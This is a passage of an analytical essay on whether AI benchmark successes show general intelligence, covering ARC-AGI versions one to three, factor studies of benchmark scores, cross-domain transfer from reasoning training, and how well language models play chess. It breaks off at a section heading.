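Chollet himself had sketched a solver in which engineers would write a small programming language of grid operations, and a computer would combine the operations into programs, keep those that turned every example input into its output, and submit the best three. The leading entrants in the first public contest, in 2020, used much the same method. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible four-step programs, but the examples eliminate nearly all of them at once. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49 per cent, so about half the hidden test could be solved by Deep Blue's combination of engineers' knowledge and fast search.

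Competitors then trained neural networks on similar puzzles. A puzzle with three example pairs provides three practice exercises, since the network can try to predict any one output from the other two pairs. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The top score in the 2024 contest, 55.5 per cent, came from this kind of training. Chollet had warned in 2019 that a good test should not let developers generate new practice data at will, but they evidently could for ARC.

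In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a narrow system, a small network that he trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned only from the puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden, and it solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation set. Vakde points out that every concept the evaluation puzzles need also appears in the training puzzles. His network scored 7 per cent on the second version of the test.

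OpenAI's o3 did far better in December 2024, using a different method. It scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts per puzzle. This cost roughly $20 a puzzle by the first estimate, and about ten times as much by later estimates based on the price of a comparable model. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5 per cent, so 172 times as much computation added only 12 points. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that did not reason at length before answering, had scored about 5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to reason, and less came from sampling a very large number of attempts.

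OpenAI had trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and Chollet had published the training set partly so that systems could learn the basic concepts. But nobody tested a version of the model that hadn't trained on the puzzles, so it isn't clear how much this training helped.

The people who ran the test cared how much o3's success cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, kept by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, plots scores against cost per task because the foundation considers solving problems with minimal resources part of intelligence. This standard differs slightly from the 2019 formula, which counts information rather than money, although Chollet mentioned at the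 time that one could also measure computation and energy.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the return of program search

The second version, from March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules that interact or apply in several steps, and its designers tried to remove puzzles that simple program search could solve. People with no training together solved every puzzle, and the average test-taker scored around 60 per cent. The foundation estimated that o3, which had done so well on the first version, would have scored about 4 per cent.

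Scores then rose quickly, though on different sets of puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24.0 per cent of the private puzzles at 20 cents each, under tight limits on computing. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in December the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to reach 75 per cent on the public set, for less than $8 a puzzle. A year later the best contest entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the Grand Prize.

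ARC Prize (2025) credited much of the first year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a model writes a program for the puzzle, runs it on the examples, compares the results with the correct outputs and revises the program. In the puzzle above, a program that fills the whole column would pass the first example and fail the second. The only wrong cell would be the one above the 5, which is nearly enough to identify the fix.

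*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry in the 2026 contest that took this further. Several coding agents write and test programs separately, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. They all run on an openly available language model, compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices rather than any single one. This was a return to program search, but with a general language model proposing the programs instead of a computer trying every combination of an engineer's operations.

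Narrow systems also improved, though much less. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is about what the third-placed team scored on the private puzzles in 2025, at one five-thousandth of the cost. The program also rediscovered known equations from noisy data, so it isn't purely a puzzle solver. Because systems like these can reach such scores, a middling ARC result is nearly worthless as evidence of generality. A score of 85 per cent or more is better evidence, since neither system came near it.

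### ARC-AGI-3, and the importance of memory

Chollet had already complained in 2019 that his test was too static, because real problem-solving involves trying something and seeing what happens. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of hundreds of handmade, turn-based games that give no instructions, rules or goals. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The score rewards efficiency, so a player who makes many unnecessary moves before finishing a level scores poorly on it. People could finish every game. The best AI system at release scored 0.26 per cent, and by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

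OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and had finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which people find easy. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation for part of this gap. The model's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history once that grew too long. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six.

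The foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The foundation uses this set-up to compare companies' models on equal terms, and reports results with retained reasoning separately. The difference between the two sets of results is still very large for newer models. The first row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal.

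| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 per cent, $26,098 | 99.9 per cent, $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 per cent | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 per cent | 97.5 per cent |

If the question is whether models can do what people do, it seems fairer to let them keep their reasoning between turns. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers why they pressed each button, and nobody would erase that memory to test them. The standard scores are still useful for comparing models, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes.

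Software around the model can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores in the standard set-up also rose from below 1 per cent to 81 per cent in about seven months. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra worked differently, turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort for about half as much, because more reasoning replaced trial and error and it needed fewer moves. Extra computation had also raised o3's scores, but at greater expense.

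In 2026 the model made up a suitable language for each game by itself, which is the best evidence in ARC's history against the comparison with Deep Blue. In 2020 engineers wrote the language in which a computer searched for solutions, so by Chollet's reasoning the intelligence was mostly theirs.

A high score would be even better evidence if outsiders knew what the model had practised. ARC Prize (2026) argues that players can't memorise the games because the ones used for scoring are hidden. That rules out stored answers, but a developer can study the public games and build thousands of similar ones for training. The foundation found signs of such practice on earlier versions of the test. In 2025 it noticed a model correctly using the puzzles' usual colour names, although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

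### What the foundation says a high score means

In 2019 Chollet thought that a machine that matched people on ARC would have a range close to that of human thought, and that people could program it to do a wide variety of tasks by showing it a few examples. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess, particularly if ARC had shortcuts that required no intelligence.

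François Chollet was more cautious after o3's result. He said that passing ARC did not amount to AGI, and that he didn't think o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. At the end of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation said on its website that AGI "remains unsolved" and needed new ideas. The foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its tests measure the remaining gap.

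Chollet retreated from his original claim, but he had stated in advance the conditions under which he would, and the 2020 entries met them. The retreat would look more like an evasion if he had just named a harder puzzle.

Nobody has established how well ARC scores predict anything else. Chollet listed this as a weakness of his test in 2019 and suggested comparing scores with performance on real-world tasks once machines could solve the puzzles. In an October 2026 report on Astra's two results, EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from real occupations. The ARC score therefore does not show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work.

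### The chess pattern again?

Critics see a faster version of what happened in chess, in which researchers name a test of general intelligence, machines pass it, and the researchers replace it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted just over five years until o3, ARC-AGI-2 about nine months until Poetiq's system passed the average person's score, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months until Astra scored 99.9 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about how to judge claims of AGI, raises the related concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

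The foundation defends replacing each test after machines pass it, saying this is the purpose of the series because each version isolates a particular ability that current machines lack. A good argument for this is that failing such a test is strong evidence that a machine is not general. Nearly any adult would score above 20 per cent on an ARC test. Suppose 99 per cent of general systems would too, along with half of narrow ones. If a machine starts with a 10 per cent chance of being general, a score below 20 per cent cuts that chance to about 0.2 per cent. Failing the mathematical olympiad is not such evidence, and neither was losing to Kasparov at chess, because almost everybody would do the same.

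ARC has been more useful for showing that machines were not general than for showing that they were, but even this use depends on a fair set-up. If half of all general systems would fail because they lost their reasoning between moves, a failure would leave the estimated probability that a system is general at 10 per cent, where it started. The near-zero scores of spring 2026 were therefore weaker evidence against generality than they seemed.

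The tests are lasting less and less time, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because scores would rise faster whether developers were training for each new version or models were becoming more general. The near-zero first scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are only weak support for the critics, even though no developer had practised for those versions yet. The designers were looking for tasks that current machines couldn't do, and a test made that way will start near zero however general the machines have become, as long as they have some weakness left to find.

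A fixed test probably can't stop companies from preparing their systems for it. Hiding the questions protects the answers, but once the format is public, a company with enough money can produce as much practice material as it likes. Harder puzzles in the same format only make that practice more expensive. Chollet had asked for a game that nobody could practise for before the evaluation, and no test keeps that property for long after its release.

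Changing the tasks after training would help more. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a developer train a system on one video game, and that an independent referee then give it related games the developer had never seen and count how much experience it needed to play them well. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single puzzle, and tests whether a model that has found the rule can also use it in closely related tasks. For the puzzle above, these might include drawing an input that would produce a given output, or finding the error in someone else's answer. Developers could train for these variations too once they became standard.

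Chollet's criterion avoids the difficulty because it depends on whether people can keep producing new tests, rather than whether machines pass any particular one. By that standard, the plans for the next version may be more revealing than the latest scores. The foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will include tasks that require creating new ideas. Most people find that hard too. If ordinary people struggle with the new test, a machine's failure will no longer be strong evidence that it lacks general intelligence, and the test will no longer measure the kind of gap between people and machines that made the first three versions informative.

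## Whether skill at one task comes with skill at others

Deep Blue could only play chess, so its skill at chess did not indicate any other ability. People who do well on one mental test, by contrast, tend to do well on quite different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, was the reason. According to *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of such tests.

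An olympiad medal is much better evidence about a language model's other abilities if skills tend to go together in models, as they do in people, than if models are like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Researchers have compared many models to see whether those good at one task are also good at others. They have also trained individual models on one subject and checked what else improved.

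### One dimension behind many scores

Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding a common dimension in a set of scores. Most studies of language models use a closely related method, principal component analysis. The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and usually rescales the columns to the same average and spread so that no test dominates because its scores vary more. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If the same models do well on every test, a roughly equal weighting captures most of the variation, but if scores on the tests are unrelated, no weighting captures much more than a single test would.

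When *K* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, *r*, this weighted sum (the first component) captures a share of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With eight tests, the share is 12.5 per cent if *r* is 0 and about 80 per cent if *r* is 0.77.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models on eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. Those models are now very old, but the result has held up in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models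 on ten tests.

Ruan and his co-authors also used the pattern to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. They based the prediction on ordinary test scores and on models weaker than GPT-3.5. Nobody could have used Deep Blue's chess results to predict how well it would do at other tasks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model with one number. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. In their formula, a model has a capability *C*, a test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score is

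1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Under the formula, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has *D* fixed at 0 and *α* at 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent. The predictions were good on tests that many models had taken. R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.71 for tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

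Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the common factor explained only about half the variance in its data, which was limited to tests from 2023 onwards. The next component combined strength at operating computers and other agent tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized this pattern as Claude's, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's.

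This second component was only borderline statistically significant. But it matched Anthropic's known priorities, which suggests that a company's models improve mainly at what the company works on.

### Why scores might rise together anyway

That possibility leads to the main objection to the factor studies. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models have them all only because customers want them and developers work on each one. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, seemed to fit the contingent world, while early language models seemed to fit the deep one because training on ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs at many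 language tasks.

Test scores can correlate strongly even if getting better at one skill never helps with another. Suppose a model's release date accounts for three-quarters of the variance in its score on each of ten tests, because every company works on every skill every year, and the remaining quarter is unrelated from one test to the next. Every pair of tests will then correlate at 0.75, and the first principal component will capture 77.5 per cent of the variance. These figures are very close to the real ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. The correlation was nearly as high between tests from different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79). Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, since a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test.

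Comparing models of about the same age removes much of this effect. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute did this with four tests in *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from after September 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. He reads this as a sign that models are specialising, but four models are too few to show it. Even if scores on the four tests were unrelated, the first component would on average account for more than half the variance among four models, so the 64 per cent is hardly distinguishable from chance.

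The choice of tests also affects how many dimensions a study finds. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions and found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Ten of its 16 tests came from a safety suite, which measures, for example, whether a model refuses to help write a phishing email. A researcher who includes only tests of reasoning and knowledge won't find a safety dimension, and may conclude that models differ in only one way.

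The choice of models has a similar effect, which matters for the comparison with chess. These studies cover language models, nearly all of which are general-purpose by design. If the table also had rows for Stockfish, AlphaFold and a pocket calculator, the correlations would shrink. A strong common factor therefore shows that companies now build broad systems, which was not true in 1997, rather than that skill at one task makes a system skilled at others.

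Epoch AI suggests telling the two possibilities apart by finding an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models have been trained on. ARC-AGI-3 was probably close to such a test when it was new, and models that did well on almost every other test scored close to zero on it, though this was partly because of the set-up.

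### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a model on one subject, because they then know what it practised. If the model gets better at programming after practising only mathematics, extra programming practice can't explain the improvement.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains on other tasks, and some had got worse. Training method was a better predictor than size or design of whether gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning did much better outside mathematics than models trained by imitation, which did badly.

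The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. In the imitation version, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with correct final answers, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them word by word. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives scores in per cent.

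| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
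| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two trained models are almost equally good at contest mathematics, but one became a better programmer and kept its ability to follow instructions, while the other got worse at both. Their mathematics scores alone would not have revealed this difference. As with chess, skill at one task did not guarantee skill at others, but here it sometimes did come with other skills, depending on how the model acquired it.

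Some of these changes probably don't reflect changes in ability. HaluEval consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3 per cent is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Huan and colleagues found a likely cause when they asked the models to write a resignation email. Imitation had changed which words the model favoured at 158 points in the text, compared with only 14 for reinforcement learning. The changes under imitation were often toward words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working for a hard problem. The huge gain in planning under both methods may also come partly from learning to answer in the expected form.

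Imitation isn't always harmful either. *ROSS* (2026) describes experiments with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on mathematics. Training it further to imitate its own correct solutions raised its scores in programming and following instructions too. The damage in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from copying another model's way of writing.

### What kind of skill transfers

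If practice at mathematics teaches a general reasoning skill, it should improve reasoning more than practice at conversation does. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using reinforcement learning with 5,000 prompts at a time. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, although the problem set contained almost no programming.

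But training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies for quality, did nearly as well. It raised the programming score to 82.3 per cent and the score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 71.6 to 79.2, against 79.8 for the model that had practised mathematics. This is probably because the model had already learned both subjects from the text it first trained on and almost any sensible practice made it use them better, since chat can't have taught it much mathematics. Yin and her colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to format their answers and found that most of the gain in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors.

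Transfer in the other direction was weaker. AlpacaEval gives models open-ended requests and measures how often a judge prefers their replies. Mathematical training raised a model's score from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, while chat training raised it to 61.2 per cent. Mathematical training helped, but less than half as much as chat training.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results for transfer. The same small model improved at mathematics by 18 to 26 points whatever subject it practised, but its performance on logic depended much more on what it practised. The logic test used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some islanders always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Practising these puzzles raised the model's score from 21 per cent to almost 98, while practising mathematics raised it only to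 30, even though the puzzles require only careful deduction, which mathematics is supposed to teach.

Training on one subject could also reduce skill at another. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on graduate-level questions, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4 per cent. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a score of 40.8 per cent.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles in its original training, so there was less for practice to draw out on the puzzles. Consistent with this, the earlier *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science through practice in other subjects, but mostly needed direct practice to improve at logic, simulation and work with tables.

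In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, roughly the reverse of the results above. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject, and performance improved in nine. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other subjects, whereas Yang and colleagues found it the easiest to improve this way. In *Gym-V* (2026), which uses image-based tasks, models trained on a wide mix of problems transferred their skill better than models trained only on geometry. The geometry-only models sometimes learned a habit that was wrong for other tasks. The size and even the direction of transfer evidently depend on the model, the training material and the test.

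Still, a language model that gets better at mathematics through reinforcement learning usually gets better at something else too, whereas Deep Blue's skill at chess carried over to nothing else. The gains are most reliable in subjects that the model's original training covered heavily. This only partly answers the objection to the factor studies. Developers can't have produced these gains by training each skill separately during reinforcement learning, but the original training text already covered mathematics, programs and science. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the ones that won medals, and outsiders can't retrain the medal winners to find out whether they behave the same way.

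### How several successes add up

The transfer results affect how much a run of milestones proves. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a general system would pass a test divided by the chance that a narrow one would. If a general system passes each of three tasks 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one passes each 30 per cent of the time, the ratio for each task is 3.

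If a narrow system's successes are independent, the ratios multiply, so three passes give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With the same 10 per cent starting chance as in the single-milestone calculation, the odds that the system is general rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a 75 per cent chance.

Now suppose that one training method accounts for all three successes. It works 30 per cent of the time, and when it does, it produces skill at all three tasks. A narrow system that has passed one test is then certain to pass the other two. A general system would probably pass them too, so the later passes have ratios of about 1. The combined ratio stays at about 3, or falls to 2.4 if a general system's failures are independent. With a ratio of 3, the chance that the system is general rises only to about 25 per cent.

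| How a narrow system would come to pass all three | Combined ratio | Chance that the system is general |
|---|---|---|
| three unrelated achievements | 27 | 75 per cent |
| one method for two tasks, a separate achievement for the third | about 9 | about 50 per cent |
| one method for all three | about 3 | about 25 per cent |

The best-known milestones of 2024 and 2025 belong near the bottom of this table. The language models that succeeded at Olympiad mathematics, programming contests and ARC puzzles all learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, though the tasks look very different to a person. OpenAI trained its models partly with the same system. The experiments on transfer between mathematics and programming also make it likely that a model good at one will be good at the other.

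The meaning of "narrow" has changed during the calculation, so the low ratio doesn't imply that these systems resemble Deep Blue. No system built for one task could have passed all three tests, so the three successes almost completely rule out a machine like Deep Blue. "Narrow" now describes a system with wide skill at tasks whose answers a computer can check and much less skill elsewhere. Such a system would pass the next mathematics or programming contest about as often as a general one, so another medal would leave the chance of generality at about 25 per cent. A success that the shared training doesn't explain, again with a ratio of 3, would raise it to 50 per cent.

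## How well general language models play chess

Chess is slightly outside the training that produced the contest medals. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that chess data is abundant but that developers rarely emphasise it when training language models. Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaZero, language models do much more than play board games. By late 2026 the best of them play chess about as well as a strong club player, though they still occasionally propose illegal moves.

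### Full games

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. They limited how many positions each engine could search, which weakened the engines to ratings from 1978 to 2865 on the scale of Lichess, a free chess website. Every game began from one of two standard openings, and the model played both colours. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a rating of 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. On Lichess, the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz (fast games), and the median FIDE Master, two titles lower, is rated 2470.

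Under the Elo formula, a player rated *R* expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400))

points in a game against an opponent rated *S*, where a draw counts as half a point. A rating of 2071 therefore corresponds to about 7½ points from the 32 games, most of them against the three weakest engines. The other games were so one-sided that they added little information, and the margin of error is roughly 180 points either way. Gemini's lead over Sol could be luck. More games would have helped, but a single game with Sol often cost over $15.

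Newer models appear on a leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which estimates ratings for slow games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a third set of ratings, from a tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science site. Eleven models took part, and each pair played 40 games. *Game Arena* sets the weakest model's rating at zero, so its ratings show only the gaps between models.

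| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* (95 per cent interval) | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2243 (2038–2449) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 (1973–2384) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1996 (1895–2096) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 1963 (1813–2112) | 1325 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 1867 (1637–2098) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | – | 1643 (1545–1741) | – |
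| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 (1416–1758) | – |
| o3 | – | 1334 (1079–1589) | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 1072 (882–1261) | 933 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 (490–980) | – |

The first two columns give almost the same rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro but differ by nearly 500 points for Sol and by more than 1,000 for Luna, a weaker OpenAI model. The difference between blitz and slow ratings can't be the main cause, because it would shift all three models in much the same way. The main cause may be the prompt. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in how the game was presented could greatly alter a model's results. It also put o3, at low reasoning effort, at 758 on a scale tied to the website Chess.com. A language model's chess rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the set-up that produced it.

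About a year earlier, most language models struggled to finish a game. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against a program that chose legal moves at random. Models without reasoning training won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, compared with 45 per cent for reasoning models. Those without reasoning training lost 72 per cent of their games by failing to give a valid move in the required form, although they could ask for a list of the legal moves.

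The exception is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It predicts the next move as it would predict the next word of a sentence. Dionisopoulos and colleagues stress that it does this without reasoning in words, and cite an estimated rating of about 1700, close to its leaderboard rating. GPT-4, released the same year, has a leaderboard rating of 6, compared with 400 for a program that moves at random.

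Later models' results have also been uneven. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has a rating of 1148 at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a month later, has 378. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that one general ability determines every score.

Skill at chess didn't consistently carry over even to other games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had the models play two-player poker, and GPT-5.2, which ranked fourth at chess, won the most. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at chess, lost money, probably in part because it folded too many hands at the start of the betting. It came first again in Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion.

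### Illegal moves

In the Kaggle tournament, a model that proposed an illegal move was told only that the move was invalid, and it had three more chances before it lost the game. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half, where models can rely partly on memorised openings. A common mistake was leaving the model's own king in check.

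The newest models still attempt illegal moves, though less often. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move was legal 99.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2's 98.2 per cent. If mistakes are independent, Astra will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of games in which it makes 40 moves, and Fable in about half. Human players of similar strength hardly ever attempt one.

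*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a set of 3,500 questions that follow the order in which people learn chess, from naming legal moves through spotting tactics to judging whole positions. The language models of the time had weaknesses at every stage, including naming legal moves.

### Small models built for chess

Bhaskar and colleagues measured the general models mainly to compare them with their own model, Queen, which reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Queen has 4 billion parameters, and they estimate that the leading models have about a thousand times as many. Queen combines a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, with a small general-purpose language model. The network processes the board position, and the language model uses the network's internal signals to write a move with an explanation.

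The language model first learned what the signals meant by practising on questions such as which piece stands on a given square, then which moves are legal, and finally what the board would look like several moves later. It next learned from examples of explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782. In each of seven further rounds, it analysed three promising moves and the positions they led to. A second language model merged the analyses into one explanation, Stockfish filtered out explanations that recommended worse moves than before, and Queen trained on the rest.

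According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the engine network is rated 2987 by itself, and the language model only 514 without it. Bhaskar and colleagues did report the 514, but they got it by removing the network from an early version rated 1782, not from the finished Queen, and giving the language model a written list of the pieces instead. The 514 is also closer to the lowest rating the test could give than to a measurement of strength. The version without the network lost all 32 games, and so did C1-4B, a chess-trained language model from another group, which has the same rating of 514. A player rated 1300 would be expected to score only about a fifth of a point in total from those games, so a score of zero can't distinguish 514 from 1300.

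Chess puzzles give better evidence that the engine network supplied most of the skill. The early version chose a sound first move in 73.9 per cent of puzzles with the network and 9.7 per cent without it. With the network but without the practice questions, the figure was 1.3 per cent, so the network helped only after the language model had learned to read it.

Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54 per cent of 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal moves, so it doesn't simply repeat Leela's choice. But its representation of the board comes from a network that can only play chess, so its rating is not evidence that general training produces strong chess. The result is closer to Deep Blue's win in 1997, because a component built for one game made a tiny model play far better than the general ones.

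Queen's explanations were not as good as its moves. On a five-point scale for using chess concepts correctly, it scored 2.76, against 3.61 for Sol. Sol did the scoring and may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes tactics that aren't there. Dionisopoulos and colleagues saw a related problem in a model they first trained to name the best move immediately and then trained with reinforcement learning to reason. It played well, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose.

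C1-4B found a sound first move in 43 per cent of the tactical puzzles but lost every full game, which shows that chess skill can be narrow even within chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of such puzzle scores. Tang trained a model with only 25 million parameters on 13.4 million positions, each paired with its best move. The model can only choose chess moves, yet it found the right first move in 70.3 per cent of puzzles, against 53.6 per cent for C1-4B on a different sample of the same types.

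A second version of Tang's model learned only from games that Stockfish had played against weakened copies of itself. On puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, it found the right move 2.2 per cent of the time, and 28.3 per cent of its moves were legal. Tang concludes that the high scores of chess-trained language models come largely from matching patterns. But the second version trained on only about 55,000 positions, so it may have failed as much because it had too little data as because it had the wrong kind. The experiment also tested small models trained on chess, so it doesn't prove that general models solve puzzles by matching patterns.

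### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

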